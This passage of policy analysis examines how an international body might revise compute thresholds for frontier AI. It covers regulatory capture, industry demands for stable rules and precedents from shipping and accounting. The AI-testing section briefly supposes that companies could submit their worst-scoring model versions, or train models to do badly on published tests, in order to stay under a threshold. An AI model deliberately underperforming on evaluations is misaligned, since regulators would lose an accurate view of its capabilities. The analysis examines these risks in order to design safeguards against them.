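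Assessment costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If assessments cost $5 million a year, they take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, and a quarter of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. But the small company pays only if the rule covers it, and a law limited to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would exempt nearly all small developers. Sacks's charge is therefore stronger against a body that can lower the threshold later, since a cut to 10^24 could bring in many more developers without a parliamentary vote.

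Exempting small models permanently would solve this, but VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and customise. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. Liability makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. It needs no list, so it has no revision lag, but it compensates people only after the harm and only as far as the company can pay.

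Sacks is a venture capitalist with long-standing ties to start-ups, so he has a stake in this view too. But people with different politics share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticises Trump for claiming that no regulation is needed and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The companies are already helping to design the rules. Hallas (2026) points out in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the September appeal by Finland, Germany, Canada and others echoed Anthropic's own proposal for a global body. Two days later, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring AI capabilities, and Amodei proposed systems that would let states evaluate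 the most advanced models. Both ideas may be good, but whoever writes the measuring standard has considerable control over the limit, because a technical choice such as the token budget can decide whether a model crosses it.

Companies also have access to the two governments whose consent matters most. SIPRI reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta were in the American delegation to the Beijing summit in May 2026, and that more than 20 chief executives attended the state dinner in Washington in September. Their presence doesn't prove they influenced any agreement on AI.

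### Evidence from standard-setting bodies

Companies are well represented in many bodies that write technical rules. In 2017 the think tank InfluenceMap studied a meeting of the International Maritime Organization's environment committee and found business representatives in the delegations of 31% of the states. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the main European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. These figures are better evidence of who attends than of who wins the arguments, and companies have knowledge that the committees need.

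Accounting offers a clearer case. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) is a private body whose rules more than 100 countries use. On 7 October 2008, during the financial crisis, EU finance ministers called for a change that would help European banks. Six days later, the IASB let banks stop showing some assets at their current market value and allowed them to backdate the change to July. It skipped its usual public consultation because the EU was threatening to write its own exception. The EU adopted the IASB's change within two days, although the EU takes more than eleven months to adopt a Wassenaar decision. A standing body can therefore revise a rule within a week, but the IASB did so to loosen the rule under pressure from powerful governments.

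States can also capture a body through their expertise. In 2006 the US standards institute, NIST, approved a method for generating the random numbers used in encryption. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had largely designed it. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in the method could hold a secret key for predicting its output. But outside reviewers had no power to make NIST respond. NIST advised against the method only in 2013, after leaked documents renewed the suspicion, and removed it in 2014.

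Governments may also remove officials who displease them. In April 2002, after a campaign by the United States, OPCW members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss José Bustani, the organisation's first Director-General. The United States alleged mismanagement, while Bustani blamed American opposition to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a Council of only the United States and China would appoint and could recall the Director-General.

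### Evidence from AI testing

AI testing has its own conflicts of interest. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, with money from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems and solutions. The public learned this only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open. There is no sign that OpenAI trained its model on the problems, but outsiders could not check.

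Companies can also choose which results people see. In 2025 researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, luck alone will raise its ranking. A company that wanted to stay below an ability threshold could instead submit the version that scored worst.

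Access is probably a bigger problem than money. The UK's AI Security Institute and METR both depend on developers' consent for access, and Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's October 2026 review. An evaluator that criticises a company has to consider whether the company will give it access again.

### Safeguards against capture

Conflict-of-interest rules could bar the body's staff from owning shares in AI companies or judging a recent employer. But knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. If capability doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold during a two-year ban on assessing a former employer's models. A shorter ban, combined with a rule that no expert sets a threshold alone, would let the body use more of its staff's knowledge while it is still current.

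Publishing the reasons for each change to a control list would help outsiders notice a suspicious one. Evans, who studied export controls for more than a decade, found that the US advisory committee on emerging technologies had never published a method for identifying them. Evans proposed making the method public even where its use in a particular case has to stay secret. An AI body could do the same by publishing the token budgets, agent software and pass marks for its tests in advance, and withholding only the details that would help an attacker. Companies could then use what was published to train models to do badly on the tests, so the body would also have to keep the actual tasks secret.

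Independent funding removes one source of pressure but usually adds another. If governments pay, a large contributor can threaten to stop. A compulsory levy on companies, based on how much computing power they own, would be harder to withhold. A fixed levy is also safer than a contract for each test, because a company can't stop paying when it dislikes a result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates.

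Rival reviewers are probably the most valuable safeguard, as long as they can see the same evidence as the body and it has to answer them. The NIST case shows what happens without these conditions. An AI treaty could let any two accredited laboratories force a new vote on a threshold. The laboratories would need access to unreleased models, however. That would increase the risk of someone stealing the weights, and American and Chinese laboratories would be reluctant to give each other access.

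The companies would still have some influence, because the body needs their knowledge. But capture is also a danger without an international body. VandeHei and Allen report that AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 to "self-police". Even a body that listens too much to the companies could be more independent than the companies themselves.

### Why companies want stable rules

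Companies can need two years or more to design a chip or build a large data centre, and a threshold that changed every four months would change about six times in two years. Kratsios estimated in a speech that the four largest American AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. He also called for "regulatory certainty", so that industry can expect future rules to develop sensibly from current ones.

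The best cost figures come from the sudden US ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter. Its competitor AMD took a charge of about $800 million for a similar product. These are stronger evidence than a lobbyist's forecast, because the companies reported them in their accounts. (New York Fed economists put the losses in US suppliers' market value from export controls on Chinese companies at $130 billion, but that is mostly the cost of having controls, not of changing them.)

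Not all of the H20 charge can be blamed on unstable rules. Nvidia had designed the chip to fall just under the 2023 limits, and a company that does so should expect the limits to change. Several months' notice would have reduced Nvidia's losses by letting it sell the remaining chips to China, which the government wanted to prevent.

Industry objected even more strongly to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association said the government had rushed it out days before a change of president, without meaningful input from industry. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret. The next administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply, so those that had prepared early wasted some of their effort.

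Smaller revisions also disrupt plans. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave chip designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips fewer ways to show that their products are not controlled data-centre chips. A designer that had organised its production around one of the ways approved in January 2025 could have to start again after 22 months.

In most of these cases, unexpected changes hurt companies more than frequent ones. The EU changes its dual-use list every year, but exporters can expect the new version in November. An AI threshold that changed every quarter on known dates might cause companies less trouble than one that stayed the same for three years and then changed without warning.

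### How shipping moved to a four-year cycle

The members of the International Maritime Organization decided that their safety rules were changing too often. A ship can take years to order and build, and then sails for about 25 years. Amendments often set different requirements for ships built before and after a certain date, so frequent changes left owners, shipyards and inspectors with many sets of rules. Governments also had to keep putting the changes into national law.

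Under guidance agreed in 2014, amendments to the ship safety convention normally take effect on 1 January every fourth year, such as 2020, 2024 and 2028, and members have to adopt them at least 18 months before. An amendment adopted at the end of June 2022 could take effect in January 2024, after 18 months, while one adopted in early July had to wait until January 2028, or 66 months. If members adopt amendments at random times, the average wait is 42 months.

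Members use the exceptions that the guidance allows. In May 2024, for example, they adopted a duty to report containers lost at sea. It took effect on 1 January 2026, two years before the next regular date but still about 19 months after adoption.

A four-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. If capability doubled every seven months, it would grow almost 700-fold in 66 months. Shipping can wait that long because a better ship design does not make existing fire doors less safe. But fixed revision dates could still work for AI if they were much closer together.

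### Fixed dates, notice and a published schedule

If an AI body's changes took effect only on the first day of each quarter, the lag would grow by about a month and a half on average and three months at most. The body could use an emergency channel for urgent dangers in between. It would have to do so rarely, since companies would stop relying on the fixed dates if it issued an emergency change every few weeks.

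Transition periods work better for some rules than for others. Companies don't need two years' notice of a lower training limit, because they can still use their data centres to run permitted models. They do need longer notice of rules on how to build data centres or design chips. Notice can also defeat the purpose of a lower training limit. If companies had 30 days' notice and could finish any run they had already started, they could begin a four-month run on the last day and produce a dangerous model five months after the body had decided to ban it.

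A schedule published years in advance would avoid much of this conflict. The Montreal Protocol's members did this for methyl bromide in 1997, when they agreed that developed countries would cut it by 25% in 1999, 50% in 2001, 70% in 2003 and completely in 2005, apart from the exceptions. An AI treaty could similarly start with a limit of 10^25 FLOP and divide it by three each year:

| Date | Limit in FLOP |
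|---|---|
| Start | 10^25 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10^23 |

If training methods improved at the expected rate, the limit would have no revision lag. Companies would know the limit years ahead. Governments would accept the whole schedule when they ratified the treaty, and Congress could write it into US law once, which would avoid the problem in NRDC v. EPA.

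The schedule's weakness is that its forecast could be wrong. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell tenfold in the first year instead of threefold, the limit would be more than three times too high by the end of that year. If progress stopped, companies would face ever stricter limits for no good reason. The schedule would still need a body with the power to correct it, and governments would again have to decide whether that body could overrule them.

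### When the remedies conflict

Reassuring all parties takes a long time. The table starts with the hypothetical 125-day procedure from the previous section and lengthens its stages by plausible amounts.

| Change to the procedure | Whom it mainly reassures | Days added |
|---|---|---|
| Governments have 90 days to veto, not 30 | Governments | 60 |
| A second laboratory has 30 days to check the result, not 7 | Critics of capture | 23 |
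| The public has 60 days to comment, not 30 | Companies and critics of capture | 30 |
| Companies have 90 days' notice, not 30 | Companies | 60 |
| Changes take effect only once a quarter | Companies | 46 on average |

Together these changes bring the average to 344 days, close to the 12 months that an undisputed change to the chemical schedules takes. If capability doubles every four months, it will grow about sevenfold in that time instead of twofold. None of the changes is extreme. For instance, the European Parliament and the member states' governments already have three months to object when the Commission changes the AI Act's compute threshold.

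A remedy for one group can also make matters worse for another. Governments would like emergency changes to lapse after 30 days, but in the invented example companies would then face three changes of threshold in 97 days. Opt-outs reassure governments, but companies in countries that don't opt out would complain that foreign competitors can train larger models. Publishing reasons makes capture harder, but security agencies will want to keep secret how they learned of a danger.

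Safeguards such as conflict-of-interest rules, a compulsory levy, a cap on the size of each change and a schedule agreed in advance add almost no time to a revision and would suit companies fairly well. But none of them lets a government stop a particular change, and the American statements of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the United States would insist on that power.
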